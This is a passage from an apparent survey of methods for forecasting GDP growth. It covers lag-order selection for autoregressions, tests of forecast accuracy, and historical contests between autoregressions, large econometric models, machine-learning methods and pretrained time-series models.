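All three are lowest for the AR(2), but its BIC is only 0.0011 below that of the AR(1). The models must also cover slightly different samples, because the chapter's $R^2$ falls from 0.1604 with five lags to 0.1591 with six, and adding a lag can't lower $R^2$ on a fixed set of quarters. Each extra lag removes one quarter from the start of the sample. Dropping a single quarter can change BIC by 0.005, more than the gap between the AR(1) and AR(2), which is why step 3 requires the same quarters for every order. *Introduction to Time Series Regression and Forecasting* fits both the AR(1) and AR(2) to the same 223 quarters, and there the AR(2) has the lower AIC and BIC.

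The argument for BIC is that it selects the true order in large samples, if there is one and it is among the candidates. If the true order is one, an AR(0) fits worse by an amount that doesn't shrink as $T$ grows, while the penalty goes to zero, so the forecaster eventually stops choosing too few lags. Choosing two lags requires a squared t-statistic above $\ln T$, and the chance of that also goes to zero. Under AIC the threshold stays at 2, and the squared t-statistic on an irrelevant lag exceeds it 16% of the time however long the sample.

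AIC makes more sense if no autoregression with only a few lags describes growth exactly, which is probably the case for GDP. The forecaster then wants a good approximation, and each unnecessary lag adds only about $1/T$ of the error variance to the expected squared forecast error. FPE is practical because its square root is an expected forecast error in percentage points, which can be used directly to build a forecast interval.

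*Incorporating lag order selection uncertainty in parameter inference for AR models* points out that researchers usually report standard errors as if they had known the lag order in advance, whichever criterion they used to choose it. Those standard errors leave out the uncertainty about the order.

### Out-of-sample scores against information criteria

Inoue and Kilian (2006), in *On the selection of forecasting models*, found that out-of-sample scores protect against overfitting less than many researchers believe. They allowed all the candidate models to be wrong, and asked which selection method leads to the smallest true forecast error. When the series is stationary, information criteria find the best approximating model in large samples, under suitable conditions. Selection by simulated out-of-sample error does not, because under standard assumptions it keeps a positive probability of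 picking a model with too many coefficients, and the surplus coefficients make the forecasts worse.

The reason is easiest to see with an AR(1) and an AR(2). Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be their forecast errors in some quarter and let $\delta$ be the AR(2) forecast minus the AR(1) forecast, so that $e_2=e_1-\delta$. Then

$$
e_1^2-e_2^2=2e_1\delta-\delta^2 .
$$

If the second lag has no predictive value, the term $-\delta^2$ correctly penalizes the AR(2) in every quarter. The other term, $2e_1\delta$, is noise that averages out only over many forecasts. With estimation windows of $W$ quarters and $n$ forecasts, the ratio of the noise in the average to the penalty grows with $\sqrt{W/n}$. The worst case is therefore a long window followed by a short evaluation period, because noise then determines the ranking.

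Inoue, Rossi and Jin (2013), in *Consistent Model Selection*, measured how often this happens by simulating 100 quarters of data resembling US inflation. They compared an autoregression with a larger model that added four lags of capacity utilisation, the share of factory capacity in use. Each row gives the chance of choosing the correct model.

| Selection rule | Smaller model true | Larger model true |
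|---|---|---|
| BIC | 99% | 66% |
| Rolling window of 20 quarters | 99.6% | 23% |
| Rolling window of 50 quarters | 75% | 81% |
| Rolling window of 80 quarters | 34% | 85% |

With an 80-quarter window and about 20 forecasts, out-of-sample selection chose a model with four useless coefficients two times out of three. Very short windows favor the smaller model too often. With ten quarters, the larger model's coefficients were so noisy that it almost never had the smaller error, even when it was the true model. Inoue and colleagues proved that the method finds the right model in large samples if the window grows with the sample, but more slowly. In their simulations, the best windows for a sample of $T$ quarters were between $T^{1/2}$ and $T^{2/3}$ quarters, or 16 to 39 quarters in a sample of 240. These windows are for choosing a model, and if the coefficients are constant, the final forecast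 should still use all the data.

When the coefficients were constant, BIC did better in these simulations than out-of-sample error, even when the window was well chosen. The argument for out-of-sample error depends on coefficients that change over time. Inoue and colleagues ran another simulation in which the coefficient on a predictor drifted from −0.5 at the start of the sample to +0.5 at the end. Because the coefficient averaged zero, a regression on the full sample found almost no effect, and BIC led to the correct model in only 5% of samples of 100 observations and 1% of samples of 1,000. With rolling windows of $T^{2/3}$ observations, the out-of-sample comparison led to the correct model in 49% of samples of 100, 87% of samples of 250 and over 99% of samples of 500. A full-sample criterion would miss a second lag of GDP growth in the same way if that lag helped in one era and hurt in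 another.

That simulation suits rolling windows, though, because the drift is smooth. Inoue and Kilian report in the 2003 ECB working paper version of their article that when structural change is not modelled, both methods may select a model with a strictly higher error than the best candidate. Castle and colleagues found that when a break falls in the forecast period and the forecaster also has to predict the explanatory variables, the break accounts for most of the error and model selection hardly matters. A forecaster who suspects drift can also compute BIC on a rolling window, as Inoue and colleagues did when choosing lags for their inflation forecasts, though this discards much of the data.

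The length of the window can also change which model ranks higher. In the same paper's results for actual US inflation, a model with capacity utilisation had a smaller error than the autoregression for windows under about 80 quarters, but a larger error for longer windows. Inoue and Rossi warn in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* that testing one window size after another amounts to data snooping, and they propose tests that cover a range of sizes together.

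### Forecasts beyond one quarter

A forecaster who wants growth two quarters ahead can proceed in two ways. An iterated forecast comes from the ordinary one-quarter model, with its own forecast fed back in as if it were data:

$$
\hat g_{t+2|t}=\hat\beta_0+\hat\beta_1\,\hat g_{t+1|t}+\hat\beta_2\,g_t .
$$

A direct forecast comes from a separate regression for each horizon:

$$
g_{t+2}=b_0+b_1g_t+b_2g_{t-1}+u_{t+2}.
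$$

The benefit of a direct forecast over an iterated one depends on the lag order. US growth has a correlation of 0.26 with growth two quarters earlier. When forecasting two quarters ahead, an iterated AR(1) gives the latest quarter a weight of only $0.33^2=0.11$, whereas a direct regression on one lag gives it 0.26, which lowers the mean squared error by 2.4% if the coefficients are known. An iterated AR(2) gives a weight of about 0.25, so its error is almost the same as the direct regression's. Direct forecasting therefore helps mainly when the one-quarter model has too few lags, and only adds estimation error when the lags are already right.

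Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, tested this on 170 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002. They forecast each series 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead on an expanding window, starting in 1979 in most cases. They set the lag order in four ways: fixed at 4 months, fixed at 12 months, or chosen from 0 to 12 months by AIC or by BIC. They recalculated both criteria every month from the data available at that date. The table gives the average ratio of the direct forecast's mean squared error to the iterated forecast's, so a value above one means iteration was more accurate on average.

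| Lag rule | 135 other series: 3 months | 12 months | 24 months | 35 price, wage and money series: 3 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 lags | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.09 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 12 lags | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| BIC | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| AIC | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.11 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

For output, employment, construction and financial series, iterated forecasts were on average at least as accurate as direct forecasts under every rule for choosing the lag order, and their advantage grew with the horizon. Direct forecasts helped for prices, wages and money, which need long lags, but only when the one-month model had too few lags, and the benefit disappeared when it had 12.

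The study also compared the lag rules. For the 135 series other than prices, wages and money, no rule had a lower average error than iterating a fixed four-lag model. Choosing the order by AIC or BIC raised the mean squared error by 1 or 2%, and using 12 lags raised it by 1 to 5%. For the price, wage and money series, the 12-lag model cut the error by 12 to 21%. AIC did best across all 170 series because it allowed short lags for some and long lags for others.

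GDP behaves more like the first group, so iterating a short autoregression is a sensible default. Marcellino and colleagues also cite work by Ang, Piazzesi and Wei, in which iterated forecasts of US GDP growth beat direct ones during the 1990s, using interest rates as predictors. But the 170 series are monthly and do not include GDP, and four monthly lags cover only a little over one quarter. The results therefore do not show whether a quarterly AR(4) forecasts better than an AR(1).

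Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann reached a similar conclusion from theory and simulations in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*. They recommend iterating when the sample is small or the horizon long, and considering direct forecasts when the one-period model may be badly specified. Marcellino and colleagues mention a middle course they did not try, which is to iterate the one-quarter model but choose its order by the error at the horizon of interest.

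### Testing whether two orders differ

The order with the smallest RMSFE may owe its place to luck. The usual check is the Diebold–Mariano test. For each quarter, take the difference between the two squared errors, $d_t=e_{1t}^2-e_{2t}^2$, and divide its average by its standard error:

$$
DM=\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}} ,
$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ the number of forecasts. A value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose an AR(1) has an RMSFE of 1.00 over 26 quarters and an AR(2) has 0.97, with $s_d=0.5$. Then

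$$
\bar d=1.00^2-0.97^2=0.059,\qquad
DM=\frac{0.059}{0.5/\sqrt{26}}=\frac{0.059}{0.098}=0.60 .
$$

Chance alone could easily produce a 3% improvement over six and a half years. If the averages stayed the same, the t-ratio would reach 1.96 only after about 275 quarters, or 69 years. To reach it in 26 quarters, the AR(2) would need an RMSFE of about 0.90. The US autocorrelations suggest that the true gain from a second lag is closer to 1%.

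For forecasts more than one quarter ahead, successive errors overlap and are correlated, so the standard error must allow for this correlation. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that in small samples the estimated variance is frequently negative, in which case the test statistic cannot be computed.

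Francis Diebold, who devised the test with Roberto Mariano, later objected to how economists use it. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, he argued that the test was meant for comparing forecasts, whatever their source, and that simpler and more compelling full-sample methods exist for comparing models. Another ECB working paper, by Inoue and Kilian in 2002, supports his objection. It concludes that in-sample tests tend to find predictability more often than out-of-sample tests because they have greater power, and that data mining is not a plausible explanation.

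#### Nested models

An AR(1) is an AR(2) with $\beta_2=0$. When one model is a special case of another, the two are called nested, and the ordinary critical values no longer apply. If $\beta_2$ is zero, the two fitted models become identical as the estimation sample grows, so the numerator and denominator of the t-ratio both shrink towards zero, and the ratio need not follow a normal distribution. The ratio is also not centred on zero, because the $-\delta^2$ term makes the larger model look worse on average.

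Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, proposed adding $\delta^2$ back before taking the average. By the identity above, this leaves $2e_1\delta$, so the test checks whether the AR(1)'s errors tend to have the same sign as the adjustment the second lag would have made. The forecaster compares the t-ratio with a one-sided normal critical value, 1.645 at the 5% level, which makes the test slightly conservative. In the example, if the two forecasts typically differed by 0.2 points, the adjusted average would be $0.059+0.04=0.099$ and the t-ratio about 1.0, still not significant.

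A significant result means that $\beta_2$ is probably not zero, but the AR(2) may still not forecast better, since a nonzero coefficient can be too small to be worth estimating. Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, distinguish two kinds of test. One, which goes back to West (1996), concerns accuracy with the coefficients at their true values. The other, from Giacomini and White (2006), compares the forecasts as made, including estimation error, and usually requires a rolling window of fixed length. The second kind is the relevant one for choosing a lag order for GDP, and the right quantity to use is the unadjusted difference in squared errors.

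Statistical significance is also a poor rule for choosing the lag order. The differences in forecast error are so small that a forecaster who keeps the AR(1) until a 5% test rejects it will almost never switch. Comparing all four orders also takes six pairwise tests, so the chance that at least one looks significant by accident is well above 5%.

### Choosing and scoring on the same quarters

If the AR(3) has the smallest RMSFE after the seven steps, reporting that RMSFE as the accuracy to expect from it is a look-ahead error, because nobody could have known at the start of the evaluation period which order would do best. The reported RMSFE also tends to understate the model's future errors, because luck during that period helped the AR(3) come out best.

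The apparent gain from luck can be as large as the effects under study. Suppose four orders have equal true accuracy and an expected RMSFE of 1.00, and are scored over 26 quarters, with $s_d=0.5$ for every pair. If the errors in their average scores are roughly normal, the lowest of the four mean squared errors will be about 0.07 below the true value. This gives an RMSFE of 0.96, an apparent improvement of 4%, which is larger than the 3% in the example above.

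Picking an autoregression's order after seeing the out-of-sample errors also distorts comparisons with other kinds of model. It makes the benchmark unfairly strong, so another model can have larger errors than the benchmark even if it forecasts better than an autoregression of any order that a forecaster would have chosen in advance.

One remedy is a separate validation period. With 160 quarters, the researcher could choose the order that best forecasts quarters 81 to 120, then measure its error on quarters 121 to 160. Choosing the order this way does not bias the final error, but that error rests on 40 forecasts, and the order comes from an earlier period when the economy may have behaved differently.

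Recursive selection wastes less data. At each date $t$ the forecaster picks the order with the best record so far,

$$
\hat p_t=\arg\min_{p\in\{1,2,3,4\}}\ \sum_{s\le t}\left(g_s-\hat g^{(p)}_{s|s-1}\right)^2 ,
$$

uses it for quarter $t+1$, and then chooses again. Only outcomes that agencies had published by the forecast date may enter the sum. Marcellino and colleagues did the same with AIC and BIC: their forecasts for January to December 1985 came from models selected and fitted on data up to December 1984. The resulting RMSFE measures the selection rule, which may use one lag in some quarters and three in others, so it can't be quoted as evidence for a particular order.

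The forecaster can also average the forecasts from all four orders. If $\bar e$ is the error of the average and $e_1,\dots,e_4$ are the separate errors, then in every quarter

$$
\bar e^{\,2}=\frac14\sum_{p=1}^{4}e_p^2-\frac14\sum_{p=1}^{4}(e_p-\bar e)^2 .
$$

The squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the average of the individual squared errors, and it is smaller whenever the forecasts disagree. The average can still be less accurate than the best single order. In the 2017 example, the mean of the AR(1) and AR(2) forecasts has an RMSFE of 0.82, between the AR(1)'s 0.79 and the AR(2)'s 0.85. The gain from averaging is small because autoregressions of neighbouring orders make nearly the same errors. Another advantage of equal weights over selecting one order is that they don't depend on past scores, so a forecaster who settles on the four orders beforehand has no opportunity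 to use later data in choosing between them.

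## Forecast contests against random walks and larger models

Changing the number of lags in an autoregression usually changes its RMSFE by a percent or two. Replacing the autoregression with another kind of forecast can change the error far more, and economists have compared the alternatives since the 1960s. The results have depended on which version of the random walk was used, the forecast horizon, and how much information about the quarter being forecast was available to each method.

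### The early yardsticks

Zarnowitz (1967), in *Yardsticks of Predictive Performance*, compared eight sets of forecasts of annual US gross national product (GNP), a measure similar to GDP, with four mechanical rules. Each rule projected GNP quarter by quarter from the third quarter of the previous year, then averaged the four quarters of the target year. The table gives the errors for 1953 to 1963.

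| Rule for the level of GNP | Nearest forecast of growth | RMSFE, billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at its last level | Zero growth | 24.60 |
| Repeats its last change | No-change | 19.34 |
| Rises by its average past change | Constant-growth | 15.31 |
| Regression on its last five levels | Roughly an AR(4) | 15.39 |

The no-change forecast's error was 26% larger than that of the constant-growth forecast, as theory predicts when growth is weakly correlated. The autoregression did no better than constant growth, probably because the forecasts were for two to five quarters ahead, by which time an autoregressive forecast has mostly returned to the average.

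All eight sets of forecasts beat the zero-growth and no-change rules, and seven also beat constant growth. The eighth had an RMSFE of 16.71, which is 14% below the no-change rule but 9% above constant growth. RMSFE alone slightly understates that forecaster's skill, because the predicted changes had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual ones, compared with 0.42 for the autoregression and 0.18 for constant growth.

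Zarnowitz found that only the two shortest lags of GNP were statistically significant, but adding a few longer ones generally improved the forecasts. This is early support for keeping some lags that fail a conventional significance test, although two lags of the level of GNP correspond to only one lag of its growth.

### Autoregressions against the first large models

The econometric models of the 1960s were systems of equations for consumption, investment, imports and other parts of the economy. Cooper (1972), in *The Predictive Performance of Quarterly Econometric Models of the United States*, re-estimated seven of them on data for 1949 to 1960 and forecast each quarter of 1961 to 1965 one quarter ahead. Cooper compared these forecasts with those from an autoregression in levels with up to eight lags, using the order with the smallest residual variance for each variable.

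Cooper justified this benchmark by pointing out that it contains the older rules as special cases. A weight of one on the last level gives the "same level" rule, and weights of two and minus one on the last two levels give the "same change" rule. If either rule were the best possible, a well-fitted autoregression would reproduce it.

For real GNP, the autoregression had a root mean squared forecast error of 7.1 billion dollars. Of the seven larger models, only Gary Fromm's had a smaller error, at 4.6 billion. The other six had errors between 1.6 and 6.9 times the autoregression's. For GNP in current dollars, the autoregression was more accurate than all seven. Across the national accounts, it was the most accurate for about 30% of the expenditure variables and 90% of the income variables.

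The large models lost to the autoregression despite having more information. Cooper gave them the actual values of their exogenous variables (those a model takes as given, such as government spending), while the autoregression used only past values of the variable being forecast.

Stephen Goldfeld, who had built one of the seven models, objected in a discussion printed with Cooper's paper. Cooper had converted a half-yearly model into a quarterly one and had re-estimated Goldfeld's spending equations in current dollars, although Goldfeld had designed them for real dollars. A forecaster using these models would also have adjusted them for their latest errors, which in one case cut the one-quarter-ahead forecast error by about 25%. These are good reasons to doubt that the models lost by as much as Cooper reported.

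Cooper's autoregression may not have been especially strong either. Goldfeld cited another with a root mean squared error of about $4.6 billion for real GNP in 1955 to 1966, well below Cooper's $7.1 billion. The two figures cover different years, and the lower one may partly reflect in-sample fit. But Cooper chose the order by residual variance, which is a loose rule. Even with a correction for the number of coefficients, it allows any extra lag whose t-statistic exceeds 1 in absolute value, and Cooper had only 12 years of data for fitting.

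Goldfeld also complained about the forecast horizon. The next table gives average absolute errors for real GNP from 1955 to 1966, in billions of dollars. The large model is from the Office of Business Economics (OBE), BEA's predecessor.

| Quarters ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order autoregression | 3.60 | 6.93 | 9.55 | 11.39 | 13.17 | 14.43 |
| OBE model | 2.35 | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4.92 | 5.42 | 5.82 |

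The OBE model's error was 35% smaller one quarter ahead and 60% smaller six quarters ahead. Some of that widening gap may come from exogenous variables, since supplying a model with the true path of government spending for six quarters gives it a good deal of information about the future. Goldfeld conceded that such tests overstate the accuracy of models whose exogenous variables are hard to forecast.

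Charles Nelson reached a conclusion close to Cooper's in *The Prediction Performance of the FRB-MIT-PENN Model of the U.S. Economy* (1972). The Federal Reserve had developed this large model with two universities. Nelson compared its one-quarter forecasts with those of ARIMA models, which extend autoregressions by adding past forecast errors and, where necessary, using changes instead of levels. The large model fitted most variables better in the estimation period, but the ARIMA models forecast most of them better afterwards. As in Cooper's contest, the large model had the advantage of using the actual values of its exogenous variables.

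Haitovsky, Treyz and Su (1974), in *Sample Period Simulations and Mechanical Ex Post Forecasts*, compared a version of the OBE model with the "same change" rule, which is close to a no-change forecast of growth. Over the estimation period, 1953 to 1965, the model's error for current-dollar GNP was smaller than the rule's, by 13% one quarter ahead and by 57% for the average of the next four quarters. After 1965, its current-dollar errors were larger than the rule's at every horizon. For real GNP after 1965, the model was slightly less accurate than the rule one quarter ahead, but its year-ahead error was 0.61%, against 2.55% for the rule.

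Part of that last gap arises because a no-change forecast is much easier to beat a year ahead than an autoregression. If growth in the latest quarter is one point above average, the no-change forecast adds a full point in each of the next four quarters, or four points to the level of GDP after a year. An AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.34 adds 0.34, 0.12, 0.04 and 0.01 points, about half a point in total.

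### Marcellino's 55 models

Later researchers compared linear models with models whose coefficients change over time or with the state of the economy. Marcellino (2008) concluded in *A linear benchmark for forecasting GDP growth and inflation?* that carefully specified linear models are hard to beat. The working-paper version, *A benchmark for models of growth and inflation*, details the comparison, which uses US GDP from 1959 to mid-2004 and forecasts the 98 quarters from 1980Q1 to 2004Q2.

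The 55 models fall into these groups:

- 18 autoregressions, fitted to log GDP or to its growth, with or without a linear trend, and with four lags or an order of up to six chosen by AIC or BIC. Some used a unit root test to choose between levels and growth.
- One "no change" forecast.
- Nine autoregressions whose coefficients drift a little each quarter.
- 12 smooth-transition autoregressions, which move gradually between two sets of coefficients depending on, for example, the latest value of GDP or its growth.
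- 15 small neural networks using up to three lags.

Marcellino re-estimated every model each quarter on an expanding window and used direct forecasts for longer horizons. If a model predicted a larger change than any in the past, he replaced its forecast with "no change", which prevented the complex models' worst errors.

Marcellino's benchmark is an autoregression with four lags of log GDP, which is closer to an AR(3) than to an AR(4) in growth. The "no change" forecast here holds GDP at its latest level and so predicts zero growth, unlike both the no-change and the constant-growth forecasts defined earlier.

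The working paper reports ratios of mean squared errors. The table shows their square roots, the relative RMSFEs, for growth over the next one, two and four quarters.

| Model | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log GDP, four lags (benchmark) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Log GDP, four lags and a trend | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| AR(4) in growth | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Growth, order chosen by AIC | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
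| Growth, order chosen by BIC | 1.02 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Growth, three lags, drifting coefficients | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Growth, three lags, smooth transition on the latest value | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Growth, three lags, simple neural network | 1.14 | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| Zero growth | 1.82 | 2.07 | 2.11 |

At a horizon of one quarter, the best non-linear model only matched the AR(4) model of GDP growth. The neural networks had RMSFEs between 0.5% and 37% higher than the benchmark's. Among the linear models, a fixed order of four beat the order selected by BIC by about 5% one quarter ahead, but there was no difference four quarters ahead.

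Zero growth was a very poor forecast because the economy normally grows. Constant growth would have been much harder to beat. Its error isn't among the results, but it can be approximated from them. The benchmark's RMSFE was 0.50% a quarter, so the zero-growth forecast's was 0.92%. Average growth in the period was 0.75%. The standard deviation of growth was therefore about

$$
\sqrt{0.92^2-0.75^2}\approx 0.53\% .
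$$

A forecaster who knew the average in advance and predicted it every quarter would have had that RMSFE. The benchmark improved on it by only about 5%, and the AR(4) in growth by about 7%. These gains are consistent with the small ones implied by the autocorrelations of US growth. The same autoregression beat one kind of random walk by 45% and would have beaten the other by perhaps a tenth as much.

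Marcellino found several exceptions, the first of which is recessions. In those quarters, zero growth was the best forecast, with an RMSFE 38% below the benchmark's. The AR(4) in growth was 16% worse than the benchmark in recessions, but 7% better in expansions. Zero growth does well in recessions because actual growth is then close to zero or negative, but a forecaster could use this only if they knew that a recession had begun. The reported errors imply that only about ten of the 98 quarters counted as recession.

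Another exception is the linear trend, which cut the four-quarter error by 15%. To test the gains, Marcellino created 200 artificial histories of GDP from blocks of the real one. Only the model with four lags and a trend did significantly better than the benchmark, at horizons of one and two quarters. At one quarter, its relative mean squared error was 0.91, just below the 90% interval, which began at 0.92. This is weak evidence, given that the model was the best of 55. With rolling windows of 10 or 15 years, the trend's advantage at one quarter disappeared.

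The evidence for complex models was stronger for monthly inflation. An autoregression with drifting coefficients had an RMSFE 9% lower than the benchmark's at a one-month horizon and 25% lower at twelve months. Most of this gain depended on including the turbulent 1970s and early 1980s or on volatile food and energy prices.

Marcellino repeated the exercise for 1994 to mid-2004 with real-time data, using the vintages available at each date and scoring the forecasts against first releases. The model with four lags and a trend was still the best for GDP growth at every horizon, while the non-linear models did worse than before, especially the most complicated ones. The change of period seems to have mattered more than the use of real-time data, because the non-linear models also did worse with revised data over similar years.

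### Staff forecasts and structural models by horizon

The Federal Reserve's staff can use hundreds of series and their own judgement to prepare forecasts for its interest-rate committee. These forecasts were long published in the Greenbook. In *The Accuracy of Forecasts Prepared for the Federal Open Market Committee*, Andrew Chang and Tyler Hanson (2015) compared the Greenbooks of 1997 to 2008 with a random walk, an AR(1) and an average of several univariate models. They studied GDP, its components, inflation and unemployment, and fitted the benchmarks to both real-time and revised data.

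The staff forecasts were significantly better at horizons of less than a quarter, but a year ahead at least one of the simple benchmarks typically did as well. The staff's advantage was therefore greatest when they had a few weeks or months of employment, sales and production data from the quarter they were forecasting, which the AR(1) lacked.

In *Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-of-Sample than VAR Models?*, Refet Gürkaynak, Burçin Kısacıkoğlu and Barbara Rossi (2013) compared a well-known DSGE (dynamic stochastic general equilibrium) model of the US economy in real time with small autoregressions and vector autoregressions. A DSGE model derives its equations from assumptions about how households and firms plan ahead, while a vector autoregression forecasts several series jointly from their past values. For output growth, simple autoregressions were typically the most accurate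 at short horizons and the DSGE model at long ones. For inflation it was the other way round. Relative accuracy also changed over time, so no method was best throughout.

These two studies are consistent with each other. The staff's advantage came from current data, which stop improving forecasts within a few quarters. A structural model's advantage comes from restrictions on how the economy returns to its long-run path, which matter more at longer horizons. The relative accuracy of Marcellino's trend model also improved with the horizon. A short autoregression is hard to beat for next quarter's growth when no data from that quarter are available, but easier to beat when a competing forecast uses such data or a good estimate of the long-run path.

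### Monthly indicators and machine learning

A nowcast estimates GDP growth in the current or just-finished quarter before the statistical agency publishes it. The simplest method is the bridge equation:

$$
g_q=\beta_0+\sum_{l=1}^{m}\gamma_l\,g_{q-l}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta_i\,x_{i,q}+\varepsilon_q ,
$$

where $x_{i,q}$ is a monthly indicator, such as industrial production, averaged over the quarter. Without the indicators, this is an AR($m$). Comparing the two therefore measures what the newer data add to an otherwise unchanged linear model.

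*GDP Nowcasting Performance of Traditional Econometric Models vs Machine-Learning Algorithms* (Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn, 2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, tests seven traditional models, eleven machine-learning methods and four combinations. The accuracy benchmark is an automatically selected ARIMA model in the country cases, which cover China, France, India, Mauritius, Türkiye and Vietnam, and an AR(1) in the simulations.

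Traditional models, usually a bridge equation or a dynamic factor model, performed best in most countries. In India and Türkiye, the best models were lasso or elastic net, linear regressions that shrink weak coefficients towards zero and can drop useless indicators. More flexible methods, such as random forests and neural networks, did worse than these two. The paper attributes this to overfitting, since more than half of the world's countries have fewer than 100 GDP observations and even the longest series has only around 300.

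The simulations gave similar results, including in some cases where the true relationships were non-linear. A method that extracts the common movements in the indicators that are most relevant to GDP often ranked first. Lasso and elastic net did best when the true relationship was linear and there were more than 100 observations.

Some features of the design favor the models being compared with the ARIMA benchmark. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn assumed that every monthly indicator for the quarter was already available, whereas a real forecaster has to predict the missing months. The ARIMA benchmark used no indicators, so beating it is little evidence that a method is good. For the machine-learning methods, they also tried two ways of converting monthly data to quarterly and reported the one with the lower error. This gave those methods a small advantage, which makes the poor results of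 the flexible methods more convincing.

A study can separate the two sources of improvement by putting a bridge equation between the autoregression and the new method:

$$
\frac{\text{RMSFE}_{\text{new}}}{\text{RMSFE}_{\text{AR}}}
=\frac{\text{RMSFE}_{\text{bridge}}}{\text{RMSFE}_{\text{AR}}}
\times\frac{\text{RMSFE}_{\text{new}}}{\text{RMSFE}_{\text{bridge}}} .
$$

Suppose an autoregression has an RMSFE of 2.0 points, a bridge equation 1.6, and a neural network with the same indicators as the bridge equation 1.5. The network's RMSFE is 25% lower than the autoregression's. Newer information reduces the error by 20%, and a better method reduces what remains by about 6%. This split is valid only if the bridge equation and the network receive the same data on the same dates. In Attolico's study of Singapore, the dynamic factor model was a closer comparison for the machine-learning methods than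 the AR(3) because it could also draw on many series.

### Pretrained time-series models

The newest alternatives to autoregressive models are large neural networks that need no indicators and no fitting to GDP. Developers train each network on millions of series from many fields, and a forecaster then uses it to predict the next values of a new series from its past values. Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025), in *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models*, tested three of these networks (Amazon's Chronos, Nixtla's TimeGPT and Salesforce's Moirai) on New Zealand data from 1999Q3 to 2024Q3. They compared the networks with a no-change forecast, an ARIMA model and two of the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's own models, which use many indicators.

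The pretrained models matched or beat the classical ones in both calm and volatile periods. They lost accuracy during sudden shocks but recovered faster. Because they used only past growth, an advantage over ARIMA can't come from fresher monthly data, so the contest is a cleaner test of method than most nowcasting studies.

The result is harder to interpret because the main series are annual growth rates measured every quarter, so consecutive values cover overlapping periods. By the earlier calculation for year-on-year growth, a network could cut the no-change error by about 30% just by learning that overlap, even if quarterly growth were unpredictable. An autoregression in quarterly growth, converted to annual rates, would be a better benchmark.

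The other complication is that a forecast for 2009 from a network trained in the 2020s is out-of-sample only if the training data held nothing from 2009 onwards that could help. Even if the data excluded New Zealand's GDP, they may have included other series that fell in the same quarters of the financial crisis or the pandemic. Testing on quarters after the training data end would avoid this, but a useful sample would take years to collect because there is only one new GDP figure a quarter.

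### The weak-benchmark objection

DeJong, Liesenfeld and Richard evaluated their model of GDP growth, which has time-varying coefficients, against a random walk. Marcellino raised the concern that a poor benchmark can make a model look impressive. The random walk forecast badly outside recessions in Marcellino's tests, so beating it was weak evidence that the model forecast well.

An AR(1) can also be too weak a benchmark. Ang, Piazzesi and Wei used one to judge forecasts of US growth in 1990 to 2001 based on interest rates, and concluded that the rates were very useful. Marcellino calculated how other autoregressions would have done in the same years. The table shows those results converted to RMSFEs relative to the AR(1).

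| Quarters ahead | AR(4) in growth | Log GDP, four lags and a trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

The model with a trend beat all the forecasts based on interest rates. Most of its advantage came from modelling the level of GDP around a trend, not from the extra lags. Moving from one lag of growth to four lowered the forecast error by 5% one quarter ahead and by almost nothing a year or more ahead.

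The choice of benchmark also mattered in Stock and Watson's study of asset prices and other predictors of US growth from 1985 to 1999. Two quarters ahead, combined forecasts from asset prices had a mean squared error 6% below that of an autoregression with its order chosen by BIC. Marcellino's model with a trend matched that 6% reduction without asset prices. Four quarters ahead, it reduced the error by 11%, compared with 6% for monetary variables, but the monetary variables did better eight quarters ahead. For 1971 to 1984, none of Marcellino's models beat the original benchmark.

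If every study uses the same simple benchmark, such as an AR(1) in quarterly growth, readers can compare relative RMSFEs across methods and countries. This is harder when researchers search for the strongest autoregression in each study, because the benchmark in the denominator then changes. A fixed order also prevents researchers from picking a benchmark that favours their own model.

Marcellino's benchmark illustrates the danger of searching for the best model. The model with a trend was chosen because it did best in 1980 to 2004, and the periods in which it then beat the interest-rate and asset-price forecasts fall within those years. The results show that a simple model could have matched the financial predictors, but not that anyone would have chosen it at the time.

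Even benchmarks of the same order may not be comparable across studies, which differ in sample length and in the growth rate they use. Their lags may be of growth or, as in Marcellino's benchmark, of log GDP. When an automatic rule selects the benchmark, as in the IMF paper, the ARIMA model may differ from country to country, so the same relative RMSFE can mean different things in France and Vietnam.

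Researchers can address both concerns by reporting errors for the constant-growth forecast, a fixed AR(1) in quarterly growth, and an autoregression whose order they choose again at each date from past data. All three take very little computation. In the 1990 to 2001 comparison, adding three lags to the AR(1) could have matched a rival's 3% gain over it one quarter ahead, but not a 20% gain. Three years ahead, a rival that beat the AR(1) by 20% would still have done worse than the trend model.

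## Studies that compare orders one to four

A direct test of lag order would report the RMSFEs of AR(1), AR(2), AR(3) and AR(4) forecasts for the same quarters. Attolico's thesis on Singapore comes close. It compares the four orders out of sample, but reports the result in a footnote and omits the scores. The other evidence is less direct, consisting mainly of orders chosen by information criteria, plus Marcellino's comparisons of a few specifications on US data.

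### Singapore, 2017 to mid-2023

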